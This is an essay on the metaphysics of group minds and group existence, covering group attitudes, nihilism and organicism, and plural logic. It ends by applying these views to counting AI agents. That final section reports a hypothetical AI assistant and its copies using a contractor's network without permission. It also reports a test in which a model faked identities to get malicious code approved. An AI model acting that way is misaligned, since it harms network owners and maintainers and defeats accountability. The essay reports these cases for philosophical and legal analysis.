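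Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that whether a group has a mind depends on how it is organised. He thinks that groups organised to resolve the discursive dilemma have minds, and that these can differ sharply from their members' minds. On this view, the bakery can have a mind even though its staff work in different buildings, as long as its decisions in one building take account of those it has already made in another.

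The objection about bodies concerns action and responsibility more than belief. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move, still has beliefs. So to show that the bakery has no beliefs, Velasquez would need a further objection to functionalism. Silver notes that Velasquez admits functionalism would make corporate agency possible, but rejects functionalism only in an endnote.

Silver also describes a different explanation, which Velasquez and Abraham Roth both discuss, for the organisation that impresses Pettit. The members may want the group to look like a rational agent, and so act as if it had made up its mind. But wanting the group to have a mind doesn't give it one. A functionalist will answer that if the members do this so well that the group does everything a believer would do, it needs nothing more to have beliefs.

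### Ludwig's proxies

Ludwig accepts that institutions exist, but reads talk of their attitudes as shorthand for what individuals and their proxies do. Suppose the bakery's spokeswoman announces that the bakery intends to open in Ashby. She is a proxy because the directors and others accept rules under which what she says in that role counts as their announcement. "The bakery intends to open in Ashby" is then shorthand for what these people have decided and what the rules allow them to do on each other's behalf.

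This explains why the directors may have to keep to the announcement after some of them have changed their minds. But the full description would be long and would vary between firms. In one bakery the plan might need a vote, while in another the owner's word is enough. If somebody found a sentence about a firm's intentions that no description of individuals could replace, that would be a reason to believe in group attitudes after all.

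Finding a replacement for every sentence about group attitudes wouldn't show that groups lack them, since a reductionist can say that the bakery's intention consists in exactly the facts Ludwig describes.

### How a group could act without attitudes

People who deny group attitudes may still want to say that groups act. Amazon bought Whole Foods, for instance, and it makes sense to ask why. According to the standard theory of action, something I do is an action if mental states cause it in the right way. I walk to the fridge because I want milk and believe there is some there. If Amazon has no desires or beliefs, it seems to follow that buying Whole Foods wasn't an action of Amazon's.

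Silver thinks the theory puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because action is essentially behaviour that responds to reasons. My beliefs and desires matter because they let me take account of my reasons and move me to act on them. A group's members can take account of its reasons and act on them for it. For example, Amazon's strategy was to enter the grocery business, so analysts looked for suitable firms and the directors considered Whole Foods with that strategy in mind. If the price had been too high, Amazon would not have bought the company. So Amazon acted for a reason, even if only its employees had thoughts about that reason.

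On this account, if groups have no attitudes, some familiar explanations are false, such as "Amazon bought Whole Foods because it wanted to sell groceries", since Amazon wouldn't want anything. "Amazon bought Whole Foods because the purchase fitted its strategy" could still be true. Silver also thinks a group can succeed or fail without intentions, because we can compare what it did with the reason it acted on.

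The account avoids a well-known objection to functionalism. Ned Block imagined the people of China interacting as neurons do in a brain. Many people find it absurd that China as a whole could then be in pain. Unlike being in pain, though, acting for a reason needn't feel like anything. If China did what it had reason to do, and would have done otherwise had its reasons been different, Silver sees nothing absurd in saying that it acted for those reasons.

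One might object that a strategy is already something like a group intention. Silver replies that a corporation with no strategy could still file its annual report because the law requires it. That shows that some group actions don't depend on a strategy, but Amazon's purchase did. The best answer for someone who denies group attitudes is probably that a strategy is a plan that some people wrote and others follow. A functionalist would agree about nearly everything that happened at Amazon, but would point to the same plan and people and say that Amazon has an intention.

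### A lighter kind of belief

Perhaps, then, the word "belief" matters less than both sides assume. Thomasson holds that a committee exists if something meets the ordinary conditions for using the word "committee". Her view could be extended to attitudes, although she has not said she would do this. On this *deflationary* view, the bakery believes that Ashby needs a bakery if it meets the ordinary conditions for being said to believe it, and it presumably does.

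Deflationists don't claim that the bakery's belief causes anything that the employees' attitudes don't cause, so Rupert's argument doesn't count against their view. But they give up List and Pettit's main reason for believing in group attitudes, which was that we need those attitudes to explain what groups do. The deflationists' claim may also be too easy to establish. On Thomasson's view Gandalf exists too, as a character that Tolkien created, so a critic may suspect that deflationists claim very little when they say that groups have beliefs.

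Fictionalists can keep such explanations without accepting that they are literally true. Judges sometimes interpret a statute as if one coherent legislator had written it, though they know that hundreds of people with different aims voted for it. Fictionalists need not be able to replace talk about this legislator with talk about those people. The main positions therefore differ on three questions:

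| Position | Does the bakery literally have beliefs? | Must we be able to restate talk of its beliefs in terms of individuals? | Do its beliefs explain anything that individuals' attitudes don't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong realism (List and Pettit) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Denial with paraphrase (Ludwig) | No | Yes | No |
| Fictionalism | No | No | No, but it may help to speak as if they did |
| Deflationism | Yes | No | They needn't |

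Reductionists don't fit any of these rows, because they agree both with List and Pettit that the bakery has the belief and with Ludwig that we can describe the same facts by talking only about people.

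## Does either denial follow from the other?

Neither denial follows from the other without a further premise. Someone who denies that there is a committee may conclude that nothing is left to want a delay, and someone who thinks that only people can want things may conclude that there is no committee. The premises needed for these two steps have little to do with each other.

### From no groups to no group attitudes

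In one sense the first step is trivial, because a committee that doesn't exist can't want anything. But someone who denies groups may still believe in Ana, Ben and Carla, who sit on the playground panel, and perhaps the three of them can judge something together that none of them judges alone. To rule this out, one needs an argument like this:

1. Every attitude belongs to exactly one thing.
2. If the panel's judgement that the playground should close isn't Ana's, Ben's or Carla's, the one thing it belongs to could only be the panel.
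3. The three members compose nothing, so there is no such thing as the panel.
4. So there is no judgement here beyond those that Ana, Ben and Carla each make.

The second premise is probably true. Many organicists accept that the set of the three members exists, but a set, like a number, cannot judge a climbing frame. The judgement might belong to a spokesman, as Hobbes thought, but a spokesman is also an individual.

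Whether the third premise is true depends on what a panel is. Philosophers who hold that a group just is its members will say that the panel exists, even if the members compose nothing. They can still reach the conclusion, because three people are not one thing and the first premise, which we can call the single-bearer premise, says that an attitude belongs to one thing. So the argument depends mainly on the single-bearer premise, even for people who believe that panels exist.

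In *Why Composition Matters*, Bailey and Brenner (2020) report that some philosophers of mind think several things cannot have a thought or an experience together unless they compose something that has it. Bailey and Brenner take no side on this.

### Shelves, stars and thinkers

Van Inwagen relies on this premise in *Material Beings* to explain why he believes in people but not in shelves. A shelf seems to hold up books and a star seems to give off light, but he thinks we can redescribe both as simples working together. He denies that simples can think together in this way. On his view, if some simples are involved in thinking about lunch, they must make up one thing that is thinking about lunch.

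In a passage that Wartick quotes in *Book Review*, van Inwagen argues that since he thinks, at least one material thing must have parts. He assumes that he is a material thing and not a single particle. He then asks what binds his simples together, and finds it plausible that they are bound together because their activity constitutes a life. He is more tentative about this second step than the first. Even if his thinking proves that some simples compose something, it doesn't prove that only living things are composite.

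A nihilist can resist the first step. You may be certain that thinking is going on where you are, but perhaps many simples are doing it jointly. Things would then seem a certain way to those simples together, but not to any single thing, and the simples would be wrong when they jointly think "I exist".

Van Inwagen would say that this makes no sense, but that is hard to show. One might appeal to the unity of experience. If you taste coffee while you hear a train, the taste and the sound seem to belong to one experience with one owner. The nihilist will answer that simples in the right relations would make it seem that way.

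### A pair of people

A better way to test the premise is to look at cases that clearly involve several things rather than one. In *You are Simple*, Barnett starts from the claim, which he takes to be uncontroversial, that if you pinch your arm and I pinch mine, each of us feels a pain but the pair of us feels nothing. He holds that no pair of conscious beings could itself be conscious, and asks why.

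The small number of people doesn't seem to be the problem, since it is absurd to suppose that every human being might be in agony while humanity itself felt only bliss. To test whether the problem is how the two people are connected, Barnett imagines scientists who shrink two people to the size of the two halves of Paul McCartney's brain, train them to exchange the signals that those halves exchange, and put them in his skull. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, his head turns and he says "Stop that!" Barnett allows that McCartney may have survived and may feel the pinch, but he finds it absurd that the *pair* of tiny people feels it.

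It doesn't matter that the members are people, because a pair of carrots or neurons is no better a candidate for consciousness. One might object that a conscious being has a structure, while a pair is a mere collection that exists however far apart its members are. Barnett answers that the two people in the skull also form a brain-like system, which would cease to exist if the scientists separated them, and that this system is no more likely to feel the pinch than the pair is.

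He argues that no combination of these factors helps and concludes that a pair cannot be conscious because it is not simple. He infers that you must be simple, since you are conscious. He admits that a confident materialist probably won't be persuaded.

Barnett asks about what he calls the primary bearer of an experience. We say that a house is on fire when its roof is, and perhaps we can say in the same way that a divorced couple suffers when both people do. If the panel "wants" something only in this secondary sense, the want really belongs to a member.

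Barnett and van Inwagen both hold that a mere plurality cannot think. Van Inwagen allows that simples can be involved in thinking if they compose one thing, but Barnett thinks composing one thing makes no difference, because the system in McCartney's skull can no more think than the pair can. An organicist who uses Barnett's pair against committees therefore has to reject the later part of his argument, which implies that organisms cannot think either.

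The pair also gives an opponent of joint attitudes less support than they need, because Barnett's examples concern experience. He does quote the philosopher Roderick Chisholm on wanting. Chisholm says that you might want colder weather while I want warmer weather, but the heap or aggregate that weighs as much as both of us "does not want anything at all". That seems right, but the two people in Chisholm's example disagree and have no plans. Suppose two neighbours have agreed to mend a fence on Saturday. It is not absurd to say that the two of them intend to mend it. This is compatible with what Chisholm says about heaps, since someone who believes in joint attitudes can agree that no heap intends to mend a fence and still hold that the neighbours do.

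### Is there a nation of China to be conscious?

The single-bearer premise also gives a quick answer to Ned Block's thought experiment about China. In the version Barnett describes, the head of an otherwise normal human body contains only radios, which link the body's nerves to about a billion Chinese citizens. A satellite system displays a symbol that everyone in China can see. Each citizen has instructions to send back a certain signal when that symbol is showing and certain signals arrive. Together, the citizens do what the neurons in a brain do.

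Functionalism seems to imply that the nation is conscious, which most people find incredible. Barnett's *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008) lists this reaction alongside Hilary Putnam's claim that a swarm of bees could not itself be conscious.

Bailey and Brenner report the reply that the citizens compose nothing, so there is no nation to be conscious. A functionalist who accepts this can still hold that anything with the right organisation has a mind, and add that a billion scattered people are not a thing with any organisation. Bailey and Brenner also point out that many nihilists think composition is impossible. If these nihilists are right, the thought experiment is about what would be true if something impossible were the case, and it is unclear how far we should trust our reactions to it.

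The reply assumes the single-bearer premise and so cannot support it. If several things can be conscious together, the citizens might be conscious together even though there is no nation. A nihilist also has to say that your neurons, like the citizens, compose nothing.

Organicists are better placed, since they believe in whole human beings. But Block's story includes a human body that moves and speaks. If that body is alive, organicists believe in it and have to decide whether the body itself is conscious while a billion people operate it. The playground panel doesn't raise this difficulty, because it has no body apart from its members' bodies.

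### Intending something together

Many philosophers reject the premise that an attitude must have a single owner. In their view, people can intend or believe something together, much as the forty protesters surrounded the building together without any single entity surrounding it. If "intend to mend the fence" works like "surrounded the building", an attitude can have several owners.

Stoutland defends a view of this kind, arguing that some actions can't be divided among the individuals who perform them, and that the attitudes behind those actions therefore can't be either. When two people hold up a board to nail it in place, each exerts his own strength, but there is only one lifting of the board, and they do it together. Similarly, the harmonies and dissonances of a string quartet are not in any one player's part, so the four players perform a single action together.

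This doesn't follow from the indivisibility of the action alone. Forty strangers might surround a building by accident, each looking for a way in. They would have done something together that none of them did alone, but without any intention to surround the building. The quartet is a better example because the players play it on purpose. Stoutland adds that an intention always refers to the agent who has it, since one can only intend to do something oneself. No cellist can play a quartet by herself, so on this view the intention to play it must belong to the four players together.

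The individualist can appeal to Bratman's account, on which the cellist can intend *that we play* the quartet. We seem to have such intentions in ordinary life, as when a father intends that his children will be in bed by eight. If each of the four players intends that they play, and these intentions fit together, we may not need a fifth intention that belongs to all of them. But this doesn't establish the single-bearer premise, which rules out intentions that have several owners.

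People may be able to share attitudes just as they can surround a building together. One objection is that beliefs can lead to a conclusion only if they meet in a single mind. If Ana believes that the climbing frame is unsafe, and Ben believes that an unsafe frame is a reason to close the playground, and the two never speak, then nobody concludes that the playground should close. The example shows that the beliefs have to be connected, but not that one owner has to hold them both. If Ana and Ben bring their beliefs to a panel that votes on premises, the panel's members may reach the conclusion together, and to do this they need a rule they all follow. Whether the members also compose something seems irrelevant.

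Experience gives a stronger reason to accept the premise. Two people can't have a headache together if neither of them has one, though they can own a house together when neither owns it alone. So the premise looks true of headaches and false of ownership, and we have to ask which of these an attitude is more like.

If functionalists are right, an intention is a state with a certain role, and several people's habits, together with a page in the minutes, might fill that role. A joint intention of this kind would be no more mysterious than joint ownership. But if Overgaard and Salice are right, a believer must be disposed to judge consciously that something is so. Belief would then be tied to consciousness, more like a headache, and Barnett's example of the pair would count against joint belief, though perhaps not against joint intention.

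The argument that groups have no attitudes because there are no groups therefore can't replace the objections to group minds. Its first premise is plausible only to someone who already accepts one of those objections, and that person can reject group attitudes without denying that groups exist.

### What nihilists have to say about Ana

The argument is especially awkward for nihilists. On their view Ana, too, is just many simples, unless persons are simple. So we can ask whether simples can think together without composing a thinker.

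Suppose simples can judge together without composing anything. Then the simples arranged Ana-wise may judge that the frame is unsafe, and the single-bearer premise is false. It doesn't follow that the panel judges anything, since simples arranged stone-wise presumably don't. But a nihilist who denies that the panel judges must now find something that Ana's simples have and the panel's lack, and it can't be that Ana's compose one thing. He might cite neurons or consciousness, but that is a usual objection to group minds, and nihilism adds no support to it.

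Suppose instead that simples can't think together. Then the panel judges nothing, but Ana doesn't either, and nobody has ever believed nihilism or anything else. Someone who follows Contessa in saying that Ana exists but is many simples faces the same choice, because Ana can then have thoughts only if many things can think together.

The Indian Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva, whom Bailey and Brenner quote, argues differently. He compares a person's stream of consciousness to a queue, and the combination of a person's constituents to an army, and says that neither is real, so he treats people and armies alike. He infers that suffering exists but belongs to no one, and that we therefore have as much reason to prevent other people's suffering as our own. If that makes sense, an attitude can exist without an owner, which would be another way for the single-bearer premise to be false.

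A nihilist who thinks that we are simple, immaterial souls can treat Ana and the panel differently. Ana would be one thing with thoughts of her own, and the panel would not be one thing. Bailey and Brenner mention this view of what we are as a possibility, and Barnett's conclusion that you are simple would fit it well. The view is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that people are material, because, as Bailey and Brenner observe, nearly every materialist account of what we are identifies us with something composite.

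Organicists can draw the same distinction without appealing to souls, because Ana is a single living organism and the panel isn't. The table shows what each view allows.

| View | If several things can think together | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Nihilism, with people as arrangements of simples | Ana's simples may think, and so may the panel's | No thoughts where Ana is, and none in the panel |
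| Nihilism, with each person a simple | Ana thinks, and the members may also think together | Ana thinks, but the panel doesn't |
| Organicism | Ana thinks, and the members may also think together | Ana thinks, but the panel doesn't |

### The same argument in reverse

Van Inwagen argues that he thinks, that thinking requires a single thinker, and that his simples must therefore compose something. A group-agent realist can use the same reasoning against him, arguing that the panel judges, that judging requires a single judge, and that Ana, Ben and Carla must therefore compose something. If they do, organicism is false, because the panel is not alive.

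The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general worry about philosophers who reject most composite objects but make an exception for people or organisms, which is that their reasons for the exception may also cover other things. Trenton Merricks, for example, believes in persons because he thinks they have causal powers that are not redundant given what their parts do. If List and Pettit are right that a panel's attitudes explain things that its members' attitudes don't, perhaps a panel could qualify for the exception on similar grounds.

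An organicist can answer that the two arguments start from very different evidence. Van Inwagen can hardly doubt that he is thinking. Nobody has that kind of certainty about whether the panel is thinking, because Ana is certain only that *she* is. So the reversed argument is only as good as the case for group attitudes, which Moen and Rupert have given reasons to doubt.

Organicists have a second answer. Van Inwagen needs the single-bearer premise only for conscious thought, the kind he is certain about, to show that he is a composite thing. He could keep the premise for conscious thought and drop it for plans and policies. He could then accept that an organism is conscious and that neighbours intend together to mend a fence, while still denying that any group exists. This seems to be the most comfortable position for someone who denies groups, since it keeps what is plausible about Barnett's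 pair and doesn't require explaining away everything that people seem to intend together.

### From no group attitudes to no groups

The step in the other direction has a distinguished possible source. Thomasson quotes a passage from 1989 in which Margaret Gilbert reconstructs the thinking of the sociologist Max Weber. Gilbert is careful to say only that Weber may have reasoned like this:

1. In the everyday sense of the word, a group is something that can act and have rights and duties.
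2. Nothing but an individual human being can act or have rights and duties.
3. So there are no groups in the everyday sense.

Someone who denies that groups have attitudes doesn't have to accept Weber's second premise, which is a stronger claim. On Silver's account, a group without beliefs or desires can still act, because its members can respond to the group's reasons on its behalf. Rights and duties are even easier to separate from attitudes. The bakery owes tax because a statute imposes it, whether or not the bakery has a mind.

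Thomasson replies that even if groups can't have intentions, rights or duties, it doesn't follow in any interesting way that groups don't exist. We can say that talk of group intentions, rights and duties is metaphorical, misleading or simply false, and she sees no reason to go further.

We often correct a mistaken belief about something without denying that the thing exists. When people found out that the sun doesn't travel round the earth, they changed their minds about what the sun does but still believed that there was a sun. But when people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there are no witches, rather than that witches have no magical powers. So the Weber argument depends on whether "committee" is more like "sun" or more like "witch".

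Thomasson's application conditions help here, although she doesn't use them for this purpose. To show that a woman was a witch, her accusers had to show that she had worked magic. But a department has a climate committee if the chair nominated three people and they agreed to serve. No one has to check whether the committee has a mind, so, as with the sun, proving that it has none wouldn't show that it doesn't exist.

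A defender of Weber might answer that a body that could never decide anything would not be a committee. That may well be true, but a philosopher who denies group attitudes can accept that the three members decide things under the department's rules, and this is surely all the deciding that the word "committee" requires. The argument needs the stronger claim that a committee must decide things in a way that isn't a matter of what its members do, which ordinary speakers have probably never considered.

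Botting shows how someone can hold one denial and reject the other. He thinks our words for groups refer to something if we can manipulate what they name. Committees pass this test because a council can enlarge, split or abolish them. Yet he denies that groups are agents, because all their properties reduce to those of their members. He contrasts groups with individuals, who have attitudes although none of their parts do. This contrast concerns where attitudes are found, and a group can exist even if all its attitudes are found in its members.

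### Groups that nobody expects to want anything

If groups couldn't exist without attitudes, many groups that nobody thinks of as having attitudes wouldn't exist. Thomasson's examples of groups include American women and disabled people, along with courts and departments. An electorate is a useful case because its membership is definite. Suppose a town has forty thousand registered voters. An official can count them, a court can rule that he wrongly left someone off the list, and all the electorate's members can be replaced within a century.

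Suppose the town puts three questions to its voters on the same day. A majority wants a new hospital, a majority agrees that it would require a higher local tax, and a majority rejects the tax. These results contradict each other in the same way as the playground panel's votes did, but the panel can discuss the contradiction and go back over its votes. The electorate can't do this unless somebody organises another vote. It would be strange to say that the electorate has a view about how to pay for the hospital, but even stranger to say that the town has no electorate.

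Similarly, we can believe that a market exists without believing that it expects anything. In a university town, people trading second-hand bicycles push the price down every June, when the students leave, and a reporter may write that the market expects a weak summer. We can accept that there is such a market without taking the reporter literally. One might fairly object that a market isn't a group, since most of the traders have never heard of each other. The electorate is a safer example because the law defines who belongs to it.

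A defender of Weber could also reply that he was interested in collectivities that are supposed to act, so electorates and markets are irrelevant. The defender would then be conceding that the inference from no attitudes to no groups isn't valid for groups in general, though it can still be valid for particular kinds.

### Kinds that are defined by attitudes

Group agents are the clearest example. A group agent is by definition a group that forms attitudes and acts on them, so if no group has attitudes, there are no group agents. Stoutland describes philosophers who argue that there are no genuinely social agents because only individuals can have intentions and beliefs. He doesn't need to question this inference, but he rejects its premise because he thinks a corporation can aim at a level of sales that none of its managers or directors aims at, for instance when the figure is a compromise.

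In that case, the group still exists but can't be described as a group agent. If a clerk's error turns out to have invalidated every wedding in a village, the village has no husbands, but the men are all still there. Similarly, if the bakery has no attitudes, it isn't a group agent, but it still has shops and owes rent on them.

If the bakery were *essentially* an agent, so that it couldn't exist without attitudes, then denying that it has attitudes would imply that it doesn't exist. Some people think this way about themselves. They hold that if they lost all capacity for thought, a living body might remain but they would no longer exist. A realist who held the same view about firms would have to agree that if firms have no attitudes, no firms exist. But the philosopher who denies group attitudes has no reason to accept that firms are essentially agents, so this argument gives him no reason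 to deny that they exist.

Other kinds of group depend on what their *members* think. A fan club whose members had never admired anyone would hardly be a fan club. But denying that groups have attitudes of their own doesn't mean denying that their members have attitudes, so it doesn't imply that these groups don't exist.

On one theory of composition, whether a group has a mind would matter a great deal to whether it exists. The theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that only conscious beings are composite. It avoids a problem about vagueness. When someone slowly fits a hammer head onto a handle, it is hard to believe that the two begin to compose a hammer at an exact moment, but the alternative seems to be that for a while it is vague how many things there are, which is also hard to believe. On this theory, the head and the handle never compose anything, and if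 there are no borderline cases of consciousness, there is always an exact point at which some things begin to compose a conscious being.

On this view, Ana, Ben and Carla compose a panel only if the panel is conscious. Hardly anyone thinks it is, and if it isn't, they compose nothing. It follows that there is no panel only if a panel must be a thing composed of people, which pluralists about groups deny. The argument also relies on the panel's lack of consciousness, not its lack of attitudes. If beliefs don't require consciousness, a firm might meet every functionalist condition for having beliefs and still, by this test, not be one thing. Whether it could then have beliefs would again depend on whether several people can hold a belief together.

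## Can AI collectives be counted if there are no groups, or no group attitudes?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The owner agrees, and the assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the AIs consult a service built on an OpenAI model. Small, cheap agents based on the Chinese model Qwen probe nearby access points, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the rest. The connection improves, but three months later FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, which is a crime.

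Nobody can say which AI did it. Something that called itself a particular build of Claude approved the connection, but no one admits to having run that build, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors this story involves. The assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The Qwen agents might be additional agents or, since they are not very capable, more like limbs of the others.

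Philosophers who deny that groups exist, or that groups have attitudes, may seem to have a quick way to rule out some of these answers.

### Whose AI, and which AI?

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of AI identity. *Thin* identity ties an AI's act to the human principal it acts for, much as banks have to know which customer is behind a payment. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

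They think the law will need both. If a shop worker attacks someone, a court may hold the shop liable for careless hiring, but it also punishes the worker, who could most easily have prevented the attack. Similarly, even a careful user of an AI agent may be unable to foresee or watch everything it does. The law could then try to deter the agent itself by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. This works only if the loss falls on the right agent.

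Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to what Betty did and take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, and Arbel and colleagues say it should treat them as a single agent.

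To solve both problems, they propose an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would act for the A-corp by presenting a digital key, and the AI with the main key could issue weaker ones, such as one that lets a single copy spend up to a hundred dollars. A public register would list each A-corp's owner, which solves the problem of thin identity.

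Thick identity is supposed to come about by itself. An AI with the main key has reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, because others might spend the A-corp's money on something else. A-corps that share control carelessly will tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the surviving A-corps to pursue coherent goals, even if nobody knows how many AIs each one contains.

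### Six instances and three teams

The household's story leaves too much unknown for us to count the collectives in it, so a smaller case will help. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A company has six instances, numbered 1 to 6. Instances 1, 2 and 3 form a team that writes software, and instances 4, 5 and 6 form a team that tests it. The company also makes instances 1, 2 and 3 its security team.

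Someone who thinks that things always compose something has to count every combination of two or more instances. Each of the six instances can be in or out of a combination, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but one of these is empty and six contain a single instance, leaving 57. If each of the 57 composes exactly one thing, there are 57 composite things made up of whole instances, whereas nihilists and organicists say there are none.

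| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Instances | 6 |
| Things composed of two or more instances, if instances always compose something | 57 |
| Things composed of two or more instances, if nihilism or organicism is true | 0 |
| Teams, by who is in them | 2 |
| Teams, by what job they do | 3 |

The company can't work out how many teams it has from either count, 57 or 0. Instances 1 and 4 have never worked together, and composing something doesn't make them a team. As with tables, believers in composites need to know what it takes for instances to be arranged team-wise just as much as nihilists and organicists do.

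The company may find both of the last two numbers useful. Switching off the instances in the software team also switches off the security team, so for that purpose there are two teams. But if the company asks which team approved a risky change, the answer may be the security team and not the software team, even though both consist of the same three instances. Whether these are two groups with the same members or one group with two jobs depends on what a group is, as it did for the chess club and the nature club.

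### Counting without composite objects

Someone who denies that groups exist can still get a count of two without referring to teams. She can say that instances 1, 2 and 3 are arranged team-wise, that instances 4, 5 and 6 are too, and that any instances arranged team-wise are either the first three or the last three. She can get a count of three by counting jobs, since organicism and nihilism don't rule out jobs unless jobs are made up of the things that do them.

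If the team members were people, this would be enough for an organicist. But an instance is neither alive nor a simple, so an organicist or a nihilist has to treat even a single instance as many things, which makes counting harder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) uses the sentence "There are some chairs arranged in a circle" to illustrate the difficulty. The nihilist already needs the plural to replace talk of one chair with talk of simples arranged chair-wise. To replace talk of several chairs, he has to speak of several lots of simples at once and say that these lots form a circle. Logicians call this *superplural* talk, which stands to the ordinary plural as the ordinary plural stands to the singular.

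The nihilist can describe an AI team in the same way as the circle of chairs. Some simples are arranged instance-wise, and several such lots of simples are arranged team-wise. To say that the software and testing teams compete for computing time, the nihilist has to go up another level and speak of several lots of lots.

Some philosophers doubt that such talk makes sense. Thomas McKay argues that a plurality is always a plurality of *things*, and that since a plurality isn't itself a further thing, there is nothing to collect a second time. Øystein Linnebo's reply, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses pieces of breakfast cereal. Six pieces laid out as "oo oo oo" are the same six pieces as "oooooo", only organised in pairs. If speaking of the six pieces doesn't commit us to anything beyond the cereal, it is hard to see why speaking of the pairs should.

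David Lewis objected that English has no superplural expressions, but Icelandic seems to have them. *Einn skór* means one shoe, *einir skór* means one pair of shoes and *tvennir skór* means two pairs, so Icelandic speakers can count pairs by changing the form of the number word. Linnebo and Nicolas (2008), in *Superplurals in English*, suggest an English example about a video game that any number of teams can play: "These people, those people, and these other people compete against each other." The sentence seems to be about three lots of people, though it contains no word for a team. It doesn't mean that every player competes against every other player, since team-mates don't compete against each other.

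*Superplurals analyzed away* offers a way to handle such sentences without superplurals. When people talk about several things, they often have in mind some way of dividing them into smaller lots, which the paper calls a generalized cover. We could then take the sentence about the game to refer to all the players, with a division into three sides in the background. This would suit someone who denies groups, because a division of the players isn't a further player. It would also work for the company, although dividing the six instances by membership gives two lots, not three. In *Higher-Level Plural Logic* (2025), Dimou Belegratis instead argues that superplural talk is intelligible.

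Most logicians assume that "there are some instances" commits us only to instances, but Florio and Linnebo challenge this in *On the Innocence and Determinacy of Plural Quantification*. If they are right, even the ordinary plural may commit someone who denies groups to more than she wanted. It is doubtful, though, that she would have to accept *teams*. In standard plural logic, there are some things that are just instances 1 and 4, and the same holds for every other combination. Any commitment the plural brings therefore applies to all 57 combinations, including 55 that nobody would call a team.

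For easy counts, the nihilist can avoid the debate. He can pick one simple from each instance and count the six simples, as a farmer might count herds by counting the one bell in each. This method works only if no simple belongs to two of the lots, so it can't separate the software team from the security team, because they share simples. In that case he has to count jobs, as does anyone else who wants to get a count of three.

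### The single agent goes too

An organicist can say that talk of a parks committee is just a convenient way of speaking while its members, Ana and Ben, are real, because they are organisms. She can't say the same of an AI team and its instances, because a running instance depends on chips, stored numbers and electrical activity, none of which is alive. On her view, nothing there composes any of the company's six instances, let alone a team. If one engineer works with five instances, the engineer is the only composite thing in the team that she thinks exists.

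Nihilism has the same result, so neither view gives us a reason to count AI agents rather than AI teams. If we count only what exists according to the theory, there are no AI agents in the household's story. If we count things arranged agent-wise, we may also count things arranged team-wise. Nihilists who follow Contessa in saying that a cat exists but is many simples can say the same about an instance, and also about a team of instances.

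Something in the story read the router's settings and acted on them, so one might reply that AI agents obviously exist. But it is hard to say which object did this. Olson (2019) observes in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers have argued at length about whether a computer could think but have said almost nothing about which object would do the thinking. He considers several answers, and each gives a different count for the assistant and its seventeen copies.

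- **The hardware thinks.** Olson finds this the best answer. It gives one thinker for each computer, or for some part of it. But, as Arbel and colleagues note, a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips around the world, so eighteen copies need not match eighteen pieces of hardware.
- **The program thinks.** A program, in the sense of a sequence of instructions, is the same wherever it runs. All eighteen would be one thinker, along with every other copy in the world. Olson thinks this is impossible to take seriously, since the thinker on one machine could be happy while the thinker on another was not.
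- **Each run of the program thinks.** This gives eighteen, which is probably what most people expect. But a run is a series of electronic events, and Olson objects that saying thoughts or series of thoughts think is like saying that dances dance.
- **A stretch of the computer's history thinks.** On this view, objects have parts in time as well as in space, and the thinker is the part of the computer that exists while the program runs. The computer then counts as thinking during that time as well, so there are more thinkers than anyone wanted.

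Olson also asks where such a thinker's boundaries would be. For organisms, he borrows van Inwagen's answer that something is part of you if it is caught up in your life, as your hand is when your blood nourishes it and your glove is not. He says nothing like this could apply to a computer, and the best replacement he can think of is that an artificial thinker's parts are those directly involved in its thinking. But different circuits would probably be involved in seeing a face and remembering a name. The thing that sees then couldn't be the thing that remembers, so one instance would contain several thinkers.

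These are difficulties for people who believe in AI agents, and Olson doesn't claim they are unsolvable. Van Inwagen's principles rule out an artificial thinker made of chips, because a thinker must be a single thing and, on his view, parts form a single thing only when they make up a living thing, which the chips don't. Someone who believes in machine thought could use this as an argument against organicism, but van Inwagen can reply, as he can about the panel, that he is certain only of his own thinking.

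An organicist who requires a single thinker only for conscious thought could allow that the simples arranged instance-wise jointly plan to fix the router. But then the simples in all eighteen copies could jointly plan it too, so we again have no reason to prefer the instance.

The parts of one instance usually work together more closely than the members of a team. Arbel and colleagues adapt an idea from John Locke, that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states typically do. This seems a better reason for counting instances than anything about composition. But it won't always support counting instances. If the seventeen copies write everything they find into one shared memory and each acts on all of it, their states may interact much as the states of a single agent do.

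### Counting without group attitudes

Denying that groups have attitudes doesn't change most of the company's counts. There are still six instances, two memberships and three jobs, because none of these depends on what a team wants. But we can no longer count teams among the believers or wanters. On this view, none of the company's teams wants to delay the release, whatever the instances in them want.

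Courts could also still count AI collectives by registration. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency. He describes legal personhood as a formal status that allows something to hold rights and duties, and newborn babies have it although they can't sign contracts. Velasquez, who denies that firms have intentions of their own, accepts that the law may treat them as if they did. Fourie classifies corporations as conventional legal agents and individual AI systems as controversial ones. So courts could find it easier to count a registered collective of AIs than to count its members.

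Registration also helps when appearances mislead. Fourie cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities while trying to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anyone counting agents by their accounts would have counted too many. If each account had needed an A-corp's key, the register would have linked them all to one owner.

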